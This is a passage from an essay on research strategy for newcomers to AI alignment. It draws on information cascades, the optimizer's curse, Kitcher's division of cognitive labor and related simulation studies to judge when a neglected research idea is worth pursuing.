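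*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason why value and neglect might go together. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until the safety problems that are obvious to them are solved. Solving one of these problems may therefore mainly bring deployment forward, leaving less time for problems that leaders don't understand. Those obscure problems are also harder for researchers and funders to see, so fewer people work on them. If this is right, the same obscurity makes a problem both more valuable to work on and more neglected. The post mainly recommends making obscure problems easier to understand, which it describes as almost as good as solving them.

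The post itself includes a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that solving an obscure problem may first require work on a more visible one. For example, aligning systems too capable for people to supervise could depend on skills gained from aligning current models. Newcomers also take a risk by seeking out obscure ideas, because a confused idea is as hard for a funder to understand as a deep one.

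### Replies to the streetlight argument

The most detailed reply to Wentworth came from a commenter who regards much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting as sensible attention to what researchers can solve. Solving a simplified version of a problem first is a standard technique in mathematics and engineering, as long as someone eventually returns to the hard version. Theorists also disagree about what the hard parts of alignment are, so most of them must be wrong. A researcher who insists on working on what seems to be the hard part may therefore spend years on something irrelevant.

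The commenter guessed that this kind of stubbornness has done as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to the agendas of leading alignment researchers in 2018, many of which have made little progress. The commenter believed that one of these subjects, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), had once taken up about 30% of researchers' time, and recalled that MIRI picked it from several problems it wanted solved partly because it could hire good people for it. So the field has also crowded into an abstract, difficult subject, partly for convenience.

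Wentworth's account of where the field recruits has held up worst. He thinks progress on hard problems takes roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, and he blames student clubs associated with effective altruism for bringing in people who lack them. A commenter with figures from MATS, the mentoring programme, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates, and that AI safety student groups were only its sixth-largest source of applicants. The commenter added that physics PhDs are already common there. If most of those PhDs also work on easy problems, as Wentworth presumably thinks, incentives explain the choice better than ability does. A year later, a reviewer who gave the post a negative score still agreed that labs have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

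Leo Gao replied, in a comment the same review endorsed, that most work in every field is bad, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared alignment to research on making AI more capable, where progress was extremely fast even though the great majority of conference papers contributed nothing to general AI. Wentworth answered that alignment's problem is worse because its most popular work is the bad work. Gao responded that the same had long been true of capabilities research. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and at first hardly anyone noticed the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size.

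Gao meant this as a defence of the field, but it also weakens the case for treating popularity as a sign of quality. If researchers close to alignment overlooked results that important, the newcomer has some reason to move from the first row of the table towards the second. A few famous examples aren't enough reason for her to move all the way, since nobody keeps a list of the papers that were rightly ignored.

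### When a crowd contains little evidence

A crowd can also form around the wrong agenda even when everyone in it is trying to choose the best one. Suppose two agendas, X and Y, are equally likely to be the better one. Researchers arrive one at a time. Each forms a private opinion that has a 70% chance of being right, and sees what earlier researchers chose but not what they thought. The first researcher favours X and joins it, and so does the second.

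The third researcher favours Y, but she can infer that the two people before her favoured X. Two opinions outweigh one, so she joins X too. Her choice reveals nothing about her own opinion, so everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. Fifty researchers may end up on X and none on Y, yet their choices reflect only the first two researchers' opinions, and there is about a 16% chance that Y is better. If all fifty had chosen by their own opinions, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

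Real researchers see each other's choices, but they also read papers and argue, and a cascade can break when an agenda produces disappointing results. But alignment results are often ambiguous, and copying becomes more likely if many newcomers follow advice like Ethan Perez's to start from topics people in the field already discuss. Before treating an agenda's size as strong evidence, a newcomer should find out how many of its researchers compared it with alternatives and how many joined because a mentor already worked on it.

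Copying slows learning even when people can report exact estimates. A commenter under an essay on deference simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which each person announces a weighted average of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more weight people gave the crowd, the more slowly its average approached the cow's true weight, because early observations kept more influence. After fifty guesses, the first person's observation makes up 2% of the average if nobody defers, but about 70% if everyone after the first person gives the crowd 90% of the weight.

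In the cascade, however, the third researcher was right to join X if she only wanted to be on the better agenda, because X had a 70% chance of being better given all the evidence she had. Following her own opinion would have made her less likely to be on the better agenda, but later arrivals could have learned from it. As with the two competing labs, a researcher who cares mainly about the field's progress should therefore be somewhat more willing to follow her own opinion.

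### Modesty and the optimizer's curse

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should defer much more than most do. Lewis thinks that in most cases they should give almost no weight to the view they personally find most persuasive and should adopt what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, because their own opinion is just one among many and usually not the best informed.

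Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* offers an answer to the problem of copying by distinguishing what someone believes "by my lights" from what they believe all things considered. A researcher could say that an idea looks 80% likely to her but that she would bet at 60% after taking other people's views into account. Reporting the first number gives others her independent evidence, while acting on the second lets her benefit from theirs.

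A researcher can defer to experts' estimates without copying their choice of projects. The experts may agree that an idea has a 5% chance of working and that two people should try it, even though none of them is the right person to do so. She could accept that estimate and still work on the idea because she would add more there than on an agenda they rate at 30%. Counting the people who work on an idea is therefore a poor substitute for asking experts what they think of it. A contrarian choice conflicts with epistemic modesty only if it depends on believing that the experts' estimate is wrong.

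There is also a statistical reason to distrust one's favourite idea. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option they estimate to be most valuable should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates each one independently with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates. A newcomer who brainstorms thirty projects and picks her favourite should therefore discount her estimate of its value more than one who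 considered three. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulations confirmed.

The curse can also operate across people. If thirty researchers independently assess a worthless idea, the most optimistic will overrate it by about two standard deviations on average, and will also be the most likely to work on it. We should therefore expect a bad idea to have a single enthusiastic supporter if enough people have considered it.

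The effect is worst when there is little evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a closely related bias in online experiments, where companies use the same data to choose a change and to measure its benefit. The bias grows with the noise in the measurements and shrinks as the true benefit gets larger. Estimates of a neglected research idea's value are likely to be noisy, since few people have tested it.

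Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable:

adjusted estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

Here k is the variance of the options' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose that alignment projects are worth 5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The newcomer rates her own idea at 12, but she has so little evidence that her error has a standard deviation of 4. She rates the shared agenda at 9, with an error standard deviation of only 1. For her idea k is 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 6.4. For the agenda k is 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 8.2. The adjustment puts the agenda 1.8 units ahead of her idea, which she had originally rated 3 units higher.

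This remedy requires a reasonable estimate of the average project's value, which nobody in alignment really has. A newcomer can still apply the reasoning roughly. If her enthusiasm rests on an afternoon's thought, most of the advantage she sees in her idea over an ordinary one is probably error. Spending a month making her estimate more reliable could help her more than any argument about neglect.

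The statistician who wrote the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) had co-written an article with much the same analysis as Smith and Winkler's paper, published a year after theirs. The article collected three citations in almost 20 years. The statistician suspects that its dull title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", was part of the reason, but also concedes that Smith and Winkler's paper is better, and these could both explain the neglect.

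### When a crowd can be beaten

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) to argue against Lewis's kind of modesty. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. He answers that they should look at how the system that produced the existing consensus works, and in particular at whether anyone would gain by correcting its mistakes.

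Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who notices a mistake can profit from it, and their trading corrects it. Many other systems lack such a mechanism. *Notes on Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a reader's summary of the book *Inadequate Equilibria*, lists the book's three main reasons why mistakes persist in these systems: decision-makers may not benefit from good decisions, people with the relevant knowledge may be unable to convince those who need it, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can improve by acting alone.

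Neglect is stronger evidence against some ideas than others. Alignment researchers earn jobs and grants by producing results, so they have good reason to pursue ideas that are cheap, quick and publishable. If a newcomer's idea fits that description and has been possible for years, somebody has probably tried it. But if an idea needs three years of work before there is anything to publish, a researcher who recognised its value might still have been unable to go that long without publishing, so its neglect is weaker evidence that the idea is bad.

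Yudkowsky warns, however, that a system can be inadequate without being exploitable. Schools could teach much more in the time they have, but the incentives that stop others from improving them would stop a newcomer too. If funders won't pay for three years of work without results, a researcher who correctly identifies an overlooked idea may run out of money, as her predecessors did.

The book's best-known example no longer shows an amateur beating the experts. Yudkowsky wrote that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth, and that he could see this without being an economist. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that a factual mistake undermines the example. A commenter drew a milder conclusion from the same evidence, which was that Yudkowsky's judgement was never tested because the bank never carried out the policy he wanted.

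Another reader preferred the book's example of seasonal depression, which Yudkowsky treated in a relative by installing far more lighting than standard therapy uses. Few people had studied that option, and the reader concluded that amateurs have better prospects on subjects that receive little funding and research. Alignment is much smaller than economics, which helps the newcomer's case. But her case depends on how much attention her particular idea has received, and a small field may have examined a few ideas very thoroughly.

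### Contrarianism for its own sake

The arguments that crowds can be wrong are easy to misuse. Contrarianism for its own sake means choosing and believing in an idea because others reject it. This fails because, as the table shows, neglect barely raises an idea's chance of being promising, even in a field that avoids every promising idea.

Scott Alexander's essay *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism* (2010) explains part of the appeal of contrarian positions. Fairly rich people buy expensive things to show that they aren't poor, but very rich people can dress plainly because nobody would mistake them for poor. Alexander thinks opinions can work similarly. Educated people distinguish themselves by rejecting a common belief, and people who want to stand out from the educated then reject that rejection, which can bring them back near the common belief. For example, an outsider might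 assume that training a model to behave well makes it safe. Alignment researchers learn the objections to this, and a researcher might later stand out by arguing that ordinary training was enough all along. Alexander's point is that such a position is enjoyable to hold whether or not it is correct, so the person holding it should check the evidence with extra care.

Contrarianism can also come from a wish to help the field diversify. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one commenter agreed that alignment is more likely to go well if researchers find a variety of approaches, but warned against pushing for variety directly. Ideally, variety would result from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way, whereas people who aim for it may abandon careful thinking too early and produce "wacky approaches". The commenter, who admitted to having done this at times, supported spaces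 where people can look for new approaches but was unsure how much an individual should think about variety. The commenter also responded to the observation that many great ideas first looked like garbage, saying that many bad ideas probably looked that way too.

This is consistent with the case for low covariance, which also required that an unusual approach have a real chance of working. The newcomer can test her motives by imagining that a respected group announces that her idea is excellent and plans to assign one person to it. The announcement should make her more confident in the idea and change the marginal value of her work only slightly. If she loses interest instead, she was attracted to the idea's unpopularity.

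### Telling an overlooked idea from a rejected one

A newcomer can often find out why her idea is neglected, which is much better than guessing its value from the number of people working on it. She should start with a specific explanation of why others did not pursue it, such as "This needs access to a model's internal activity, and until last year only two companies had models worth studying." She can check that explanation, and it would have kept people away even if the idea were good. "The field follows fashion" is less useful because it applies to every neglected idea, good or bad.

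A convincing explanation of why an idea is neglected mostly just removes a reason to doubt it, so a researcher still needs a positive reason to think it will work. If others would have neglected the idea whether or not it was promising, the chance that it is promising goes from 3.6% back up to 10%, and her own favourable opinion then raises it to 31%.

A record of earlier attempts is better evidence, but it is hard to find. In Wentworth's story, Alice spent months on a hard problem and published nothing. If he is right about selection, many people like Alice will have worked on the hardest problems, and a dozen of them may have tried and failed at an idea that looks untouched. One commenter compared this to cognitive neuroscience, where researchers wasted effort repeating studies that others had tried but never reported because nothing came of them. The commenter urged alignment researchers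 to write up their failures. Until more of them do, a newcomer has to ask people directly what they have tried, including those who have left the area.

If she finds a failed attempt, why it failed matters more than the fact that it failed. Suppose a competent attempt would fail half the time on a promising idea and 95% of the time on an unpromising one. Learning of one failure then lowers her estimate of the probability that the idea is promising from 31% to 19%, which doesn't rule it out. If the attempt failed because the models of the time were too weak, the failure may hardly count against the idea now. If it failed because of a flaw in the central argument that still applies, she should probably drop the idea.

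Someone considering an idea that nobody has tried can ask several knowledgeable researchers for their main objection, separately and before sharing anyone else's view, so that they don't copy one another. If they give the same specific objection and she can't answer it, they have rejected the idea for a reason, even if none of them wrote it down. If they have never considered the idea, or their objections contradict each other, she can infer little about its quality from the fact that they aren't pursuing it.

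## Models of how a research community divides its work

The newcomer can ask other researchers how likely her idea is to work, but she can't learn from them how many people should be working on it. That depends on what everyone else works on, and they may be watching what she does as they decide. Philosophers of science have modeled how a community can divide itself among several approaches when nobody is in charge.

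### Five researchers and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess at structures and build toy models of them. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses it. They never find the structure, because only model building would have revealed it.

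Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is its chance of success when n people use it. In one version the function is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance the method would have with unlimited people and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Suppose five chemists are divided between crystallography and model building, and each person who joins a method halves the gap between its chance of success and p. With n people, crystallography has a 0.6(1 − 0.5^n) chance and model building has a 0.3(1 − 0.5^n) chance. At most one method can succeed, so the chance that somebody finds the structure is the sum of the two chances.

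| On crystallography | On model building | Chance that somebody succeeds | Each crystallographer's chance of the prize | Each model builder's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.581 | 0.116 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7125 | 0.141 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.175 | 0.1125 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7125 | 0.225 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.581 | 0.300 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.291 | – | 0.058 |

If all five chemists work on crystallography, the fifth adds only about 0.019 to the chance of success, but would add 0.15 by building models instead. Moving a second chemist also helps, because a second model builder adds 0.075 and a fourth crystallographer only 0.0375. Moving a third would lower the chance of success, so the best split is three crystallographers and two model builders, which gives a 0.75 chance.

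Kitcher also derives that, in general, the better method should get N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k of N researchers, which is exactly three in this example. The term that depends on how promising the methods are doesn't grow with the size of the community. With a hundred chemists, the formula assigns 50.5 to crystallography, even though crystallography is twice as promising, because fifty people are more than enough to exhaust either method.

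To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumed that at most one method can succeed. If the methods succeeded or failed independently, the 3–2 split would still be best, but it would raise the chance of at least one success only from 0.581 to 0.632.

None of this requires the model builders to think that model building is the better method. Kitcher separates believing a theory from working on it, and gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if the arguments against the theory were good at the time.

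### Credit as a reason to leave the crowd

Nobody assigns the chemists to methods, so Kitcher asks whether their own motives could produce a good split. If each one picks the method with the better prospects, all five choose crystallography. If they instead care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful method is equally likely to win it, each has a 0.116 chance when all five work on crystallography. A chemist who moves to model building raises her chance to 0.15, so one of them switches.

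Nobody follows her, because a second model builder would have a 0.1125 chance of the prize, compared with 0.141 for staying put. The chemists therefore settle at 4–1, where the chance that somebody finds the structure is 0.7125. By acting selfishly, they have closed more than three quarters of the gap between 0.581 and the best possible chance, 0.75.

A second switch would have raised the community's chance of success by 0.0375, but the benefit would have gone to the three remaining crystallographers, who would each have had fewer rivals for the prize. In this example, competition for credit moves some people to the neglected method, but too few. This fits Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion that competitors' projects end up too similar.

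The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* objects that Kitcher's argument doesn't need greedy scientists, since someone who only wants the truth could also prefer a neglected area, where more remains to be discovered. The example supports this objection if the scientist cares about what the community finds out and not just about being right herself. Two such chemists would leave crystallography, one after the other, and reach the best split. Kitcher doesn't deny this, but he considers it a form of altruism and is more interested in what imperfectly altruistic people will do. Many people go into alignment because they want somebody to solve the problem, so altruism may be a more reasonable assumption there than in most of science.

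Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain the priority rule, under which scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others came. He treats any system of rewards as a way of allocating people among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well. Under this rule, a scientist has a reason to avoid a crowded programme, where someone else is likely to make the discovery before her. She would have much less reason to avoid it if everyone on a successful programme received the same reward, regardless of how many people worked on it.

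Strevens later took a less optimistic view. Scientists often crowd into mainstream projects more than the priority rule would predict, and *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) summarises the explanation Strevens offered in 2013. For many projects, nobody can measure success objectively for years, so scientists have to rely on each other's opinions of how the work is going. Colleagues may underrate an unpopular project, and it may lose its funding before it has had time to succeed. This explanation probably fits alignment better than the priority rule model does, because researchers can't yet test whether a method will keep much more capable systems safe.

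Credit also fails to draw people to a neglected method if one person can't achieve much alone. Kitcher considers a second kind of return function, in which a method's chances of success rise slowly at first, then quickly once it has a critical mass of people, then slowly again. Suppose forty researchers are all on the popular method, which has a 0.6 chance of success, and either method needs ten people to reach its full potential. The neglected method's chance at full potential is 0.3, but a researcher who switched to it alone would realise only 2.8% of that. She would have a 0.0084 chance of the prize, compared with 0.015 if she stayed, so nobody leaves.

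Two people who left together would each have a 0.0156 chance, which is slightly better than staying. A third would then have reason to join them, and so would several more. The researchers would settle at around 27 on the popular method and 13 on the neglected one, with a total chance of success of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Kitcher therefore suggests that it can help science if laboratory heads can take their students with them when they change direction.

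Funders can also draw many researchers into an area at once. Viola describes the Human Brain Project, which received a very large sum from the European Commission to simulate the brain on computers, from single neurons upwards. In July 2014 almost 800 European scientists signed a letter of protest, asking the Commission not to abandon research that starts from what the brain does and works down. A researcher who wants to predict how crowded an area will be in three years might learn more from a funder's plans than from how many people work in it now.

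### When everyone follows the rule at once

The argument for leaving the crowd depends on the rest of the crowd staying where it is. Suppose all five chemists are using crystallography, and each works out that a lone model builder would do the most good. If they all switch at once, the chance of success falls by about half, from 0.581 to 0.291. If they apply the same rule again the next day, they will all switch back.

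Whether one chemist should leave depends on how many of the other four will:

| Others who leave crystallography | Chance of success if she stays | Chance of success if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.581 | 0.7125 |
| 1 | 0.7125 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.7125 |
| 3 | 0.7125 | 0.581 |
| 4 | 0.581 | 0.291 |

She should leave if at most one other person will, and stay otherwise. To decide, she needs to know what the others are about to do, not just where they are working today, and they need to know the same about her.

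The problem disappears if the chemists decide one at a time and can see what the others have done. The first two to decide will leave and the rest will stay, which is the best split. Even without communicating, they can avoid most of the damage if each leaves with a probability of 40%. The average chance of success is then about 0.70, and all five leave only about 1% of the time.

Real researchers make their decisions at different times, which makes a complete reversal unlikely. But they also need time to retrain, get funding and publish, so a count of papers shows what people were working on a year or two ago. Several people could start on the same empty area before any of them publishes work that would deter the others.

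Public advice to work on a neglected topic makes overcrowding more likely because every reader gets the same advice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, recommended working on reasoning models because few people did. Each person who followed this advice weakened that reason for the next. Such advice would be safer if it included a rough estimate of how many people the topic could absorb.

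### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists choose between two methods they already know about. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models the more common situation in which scientists work on one broad topic without knowing which approaches to it are any good. The simulated scientists move around a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, made up of a question, techniques and some background theory, and nearby squares are similar approaches. The height of a square is the importance of the results it yields. The grid has two hills, and the rest of it is flat and yields nothing important.

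The simulated scientists start on flat ground and follow one of three rules. Controls ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers prefer adjacent squares that somebody has already visited and found to be higher. Mavericks prefer adjacent squares that nobody has visited, and turn back when they go downhill.

Mavericks did far better than followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both in 100 runs. Even 200 followers found both in only 12% of runs. After 1,000 steps, 400 followers had explored 17% of the squares on the hills, whereas 400 mavericks had explored 90% after 200 steps. Adding ten mavericks to a group of 100 followers raised the explored share from 7% to 15%.

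Weisberg and Muldoon's simulated results alone imply that every scientist should be a maverick, but they recommended a few mavericks among many followers. They reasoned that a maverick needs more resources, because a maverick can borrow fewer techniques and less equipment and background research from colleagues. The simulation doesn't account for those resources, so the recommendation rests on their judgement.

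The results turned out to be unreliable. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found mistakes in the original code for both of the mavericks' competitors. On flat ground, controls stood still 98% of the time. Followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, although the published rule required it to be higher. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore take one step and then return to the square it had just left. Most followers spent the whole simulation moving back and forth between two squares.

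Much simpler rules beat the original controls. Ten controls found both peaks in 95% of runs, and their successful runs took 6,075 steps on average. Ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it found both peaks in 98.9% of runs, taking 249 steps. These wanderers could tell which way was uphill, while the controls had to find out by trial and error, but Alexander and colleagues doubted that this could explain a 24-fold difference. Scientists who walked in a straight line without trying to climb succeeded in 99.8% of runs, taking 1,855 steps.

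After Alexander and colleagues corrected the rules, mavericks lost their advantage at finding the peaks. Groups of 100 mavericks took an average of 54 steps to find both peaks, compared with 52 for followers and 42 for controls, who ignore everyone else. Mavericks explored more of the hills than followers did, but adding them to a group of followers did not help the followers explore more. When Alexander and colleagues counted each type's discoveries separately, 100 followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% when they shared the grid with 50 mavericks.

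Alexander and colleagues also tested a rule that has every scientist swerve away from whoever is nearest. A hundred scientists following it found both peaks in 41 steps on average and went on to explore nearly all of both hills. They all follow the same rule but end up in different places because each responds to where the others are. The five chemists can likewise reach the best split by applying one rule in turn. A field that needs a variety of approaches therefore doesn't necessarily need people with contrarian personalities. It may be enough for ordinary researchers to know what the others are doing and take it into account.

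In the simulations, scientists also never make mistakes, so a square that one of them has visited and found worthless really is worthless. Alexander and colleagues note that if scientists sometimes misjudged an approach, mavericks might miss a peak for a very long time, because they avoid anything others have tried. In alignment, a neglected project could be a competent second attempt at an idea that someone tried badly five years ago.

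### When explorers help the rest of the field

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, thought the original followers were unrealistic even apart from the errors in the code. They spent much of their time repeating others' work, which had no value in the simulation. Scientists have little reason to do this when they can read each other's results. The economist John Hicks, for example, built on Keynes's *General Theory* rather than reproducing it. Thoma also objected that the simulated scientists could see only adjacent squares. If visiting a square takes two months, they know only about work they could take up themselves within a few months.

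Thoma rebuilt the model with two types of scientist, neither of which repeats earlier work if there is anything new within reach. When others have visited nearby squares, explorers go to the unvisited square furthest from those squares. Extractors go to the unvisited square closest to the best thing somebody else has found. Thoma also varied how far the scientists could see and move.

When scientists could see only adjacent squares, groups did best if everyone explored. After 50 rounds, groups of 40 explorers had discovered 15% of the total value on the grid, and groups with equal numbers of explorers and extractors had discovered 8%. When scientists could see and move three or more squares, mixed groups did best. Their results were also more consistent. At a range of ten squares, the share of the value discovered after 150 rounds had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points in groups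 of extractors and 3.1 points in groups with 40% explorers.

Mixing therefore helps only if scientists know enough about each other's work and can change direction easily enough. In the simulations with short sight, extractors rarely followed the most successful explorers because they couldn't see where those explorers had gone. Likewise, if an alignment researcher explores a neglected area and nobody reads her results, or nobody can get funding to follow them up, most of what she could have contributed is lost.

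Explorers also find much less themselves. At a range of ten squares, Thoma's extractors discovered more than four times as much value per head as explorers did, even though the mixed group benefited from having explorers. A fair assessment of an explorer would include what others found by building on her work, but hiring committees mostly see what she found herself. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel research could make up the difference. Testing whether they do requires data on real scientists.

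When scientists could see and move anywhere on the grid, mixing explorers and extractors still helped, but progress was slower than when their range was limited to ten. This was apparently because the extractors all went to the higher hill once someone had found it and neglected the lower one.

All these results depend on the shape of the landscape. In another set of simulations, Alexander and colleagues treated a scientist's approach as a long list of beliefs, where the value of changing one belief depends on some of the others. On fairly smooth landscapes, scientists who adopted each other's improvements progressed much faster, taking 253 steps on average instead of 995 in one version. On rugged landscapes, where a change that helps one scientist is no guide to whether it would help the others, adopting each other's improvements made no difference. Nobody knows whether alignment is more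 like the smooth landscapes or the rugged ones.

Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, argued that research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) needs an unusual amount of exploration. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Currie treats creativity as a property of research communities as well as individuals, and argues that today's scientific incentives discourage it. He proposes designing a field's incentives for the problem it faces, so that a field studying unprecedented and poorly understood risks would reward creativity more than a mature field does. The argument is philosophical rather than empirical, and alignment today has many more experiments and quick results than the study of existential risk in general. It therefore supports exploration most clearly for the parts of alignment that concern systems nobody has built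 yet.

### Keeping an idea alive for long enough

Diversity also has to last for the right amount of time. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) retells a common example, the long dispute among doctors over whether excess acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In the middle of the twentieth century, an influential study seemed to rule bacteria out, and research on them almost stopped. A few people kept at it, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that led doctors to recognise bacteria as the main cause.

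The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how a research community can settle on the worse of two treatments even if all its members are honest and reasonable. In his model, each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If the better treatment happens to give poor results early on, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

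Communication can make this worse. Suppose an old treatment is known to work half the time, and a new one actually works 60% of the time. Five scientists each try the new treatment on one patient, and each drops it if it has worked in fewer than half of the cases she knows about. If they share all their results, they will all drop it whenever it works for two patients or fewer, which happens 32% of the time. If each knows only her own result, all five will drop it only if it fails every time, which happens 1% of the time.

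Keeping results private also has a drawback, because on average two of the five scientists will have dropped the better treatment. Zollman (2007) found the same trade-off in simulations. In some conditions, communities whose members knew less about each other's results were more likely to reach the right answer, but they took longer.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that variety also lasts longer when scientists start with strong opinions that take a lot of evidence to change. Either limited communication or stubbornness can keep scientists testing an alternative until the evidence is good enough. With both, scientists keep disagreeing and never settle on the better treatment. So a contrarian does more good if she keeps reading other people's results and decides in advance what result would make her give up.

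Later work supports temporary diversity in general more than any particular way of producing it. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard to learn about, for instance because there are few scientists, each result contains little information, or the two options are almost equally good. Alignment may well be that hard, but nobody can check whether its conditions match the model's settings. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reviewed many other factors that improve a group's solutions, such as members being slow to change their habits, and argued that many of them work by keeping the group's solutions varied for longer.

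*Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* is a partial exception. It used a different kind of model, in which scientists develop theories by arguing for and against them, and found that more diverse communities did better only under specific conditions. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that anything that preserves diversity can delay agreement on the better theory. Coordination by funders is among the more promising options they consider, because it spreads researchers over topics without requiring anyone to be badly informed or stubborn.

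### An experiment with people

*Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, tested a related prediction on human groups. Earlier computer models had suggested that groups solve complex problems better when information spreads slowly among their members, because people then explore longer before copying the best solution so far. Mason and Watts ran 256 online experiments, each with 16 people. The players had 15 rounds to search a hidden map for the best place to drill for oil, and could see where three other players had drilled and how well they had done.

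Every player had the same number of contacts, but Mason and Watts arranged the connections differently from group to group. In some groups, news of a good site could reach everyone in a few steps, while in others it took many more. They gave the map one high peak that was hard to find among many lower ones, because such maps were supposed to favour slow communication.

Players who could see each other's results did better on average than players searching alone, as Mason and Watts expected. But groups in which information spread quickly did better than groups in which it spread slowly, the opposite of what the models had predicted. Mason and Watts attributed this to how the players chose between exploring and copying. The simulated agents followed fixed rules, whereas the real players' choices depended on how their group was connected and what their neighbours were doing.

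This makes it hard to recommend that alignment researchers communicate less. But the experiment differed greatly from research, because players got an exact score within seconds and could move anywhere on the map without penalty. If they had needed two years to find out how good a site was, a promising early result could have misled them for much longer.

### What a model can tell one researcher

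Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised the assumptions behind models like Kitcher's in a 2011 paper, which Viola summarises. These models assume that scientists respond rationally to incentives and choose from a fixed list of projects. They also assume that everyone knows who is working on what, and how the number of people on a project affects its chance of success. A newcomer to alignment has at best a rough idea of who is working on what, and nobody can tell her how adding people would affect a project's chances.

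A different return function can reverse the advice. In the example with five chemists, each extra person halved the gap between a method's chance of success and its maximum. If each person instead closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, n chemists have a 0.6(1 − 0.9^n) chance of success with crystallography and a 0.3(1 − 0.9^n) chance with model building. With all five on crystallography, the chance of success is 0.246. If one of them switches to model building, it falls to 0.236. The first switch raises the chance of success only when there are at least eight chemists.

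The number of researchers and the promise of the two methods are the same in both versions. The versions differ only in how much room is left on the popular method, which a newcomer can't work out from a headcount. She could ask the people working on a popular agenda what they would do with one more person. The agenda probably has room for her if they have a list of important experiments that nobody has time to run, but not if they would struggle to find her something to do.

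The models also leave out the time and expense of changing direction. Kitcher's chemists can switch methods overnight, but Viola points out that learning a new kind of experimental work can take weeks or months, and that hiring people with varied training is cheaper than retraining them later. A newcomer therefore has an advantage over established researchers, because she has less to unlearn whichever approach she picks. If a field needs a few people to work on something different, newcomers will often need the least retraining to do it. This argument is about where the field should find these people, and it leaves out what they would lose by working where there is nobody to train them.

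Communities of AI research agents may eventually provide better evidence, because someone who runs a large group of agents can rerun it with a different share of mavericks, which no funder can do with a decade of human science. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe a system of about ten thousand agents in which the project leaders are mavericks, followers or sceptics who check other agents' work. They haven't yet compared different proportions of these roles, and they list the best mix for each kind of problem as an open question.

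For now, the most useful lesson for the newcomer may be that her choice and other people's depend on each other. So if she is thinking of leaving a popular agenda, she can tell the people on it and ask whether anyone else is planning to leave. If one of the five chemists announces that two have already switched to model building, the other three will know to stay where they are.

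## How novel and unpopular topics fare in the record of science

Unlike the scientists in these models, real scientists have to publish, win grants and keep a job while they explore. Databases of their papers show which topics they chose and how much attention the results got.

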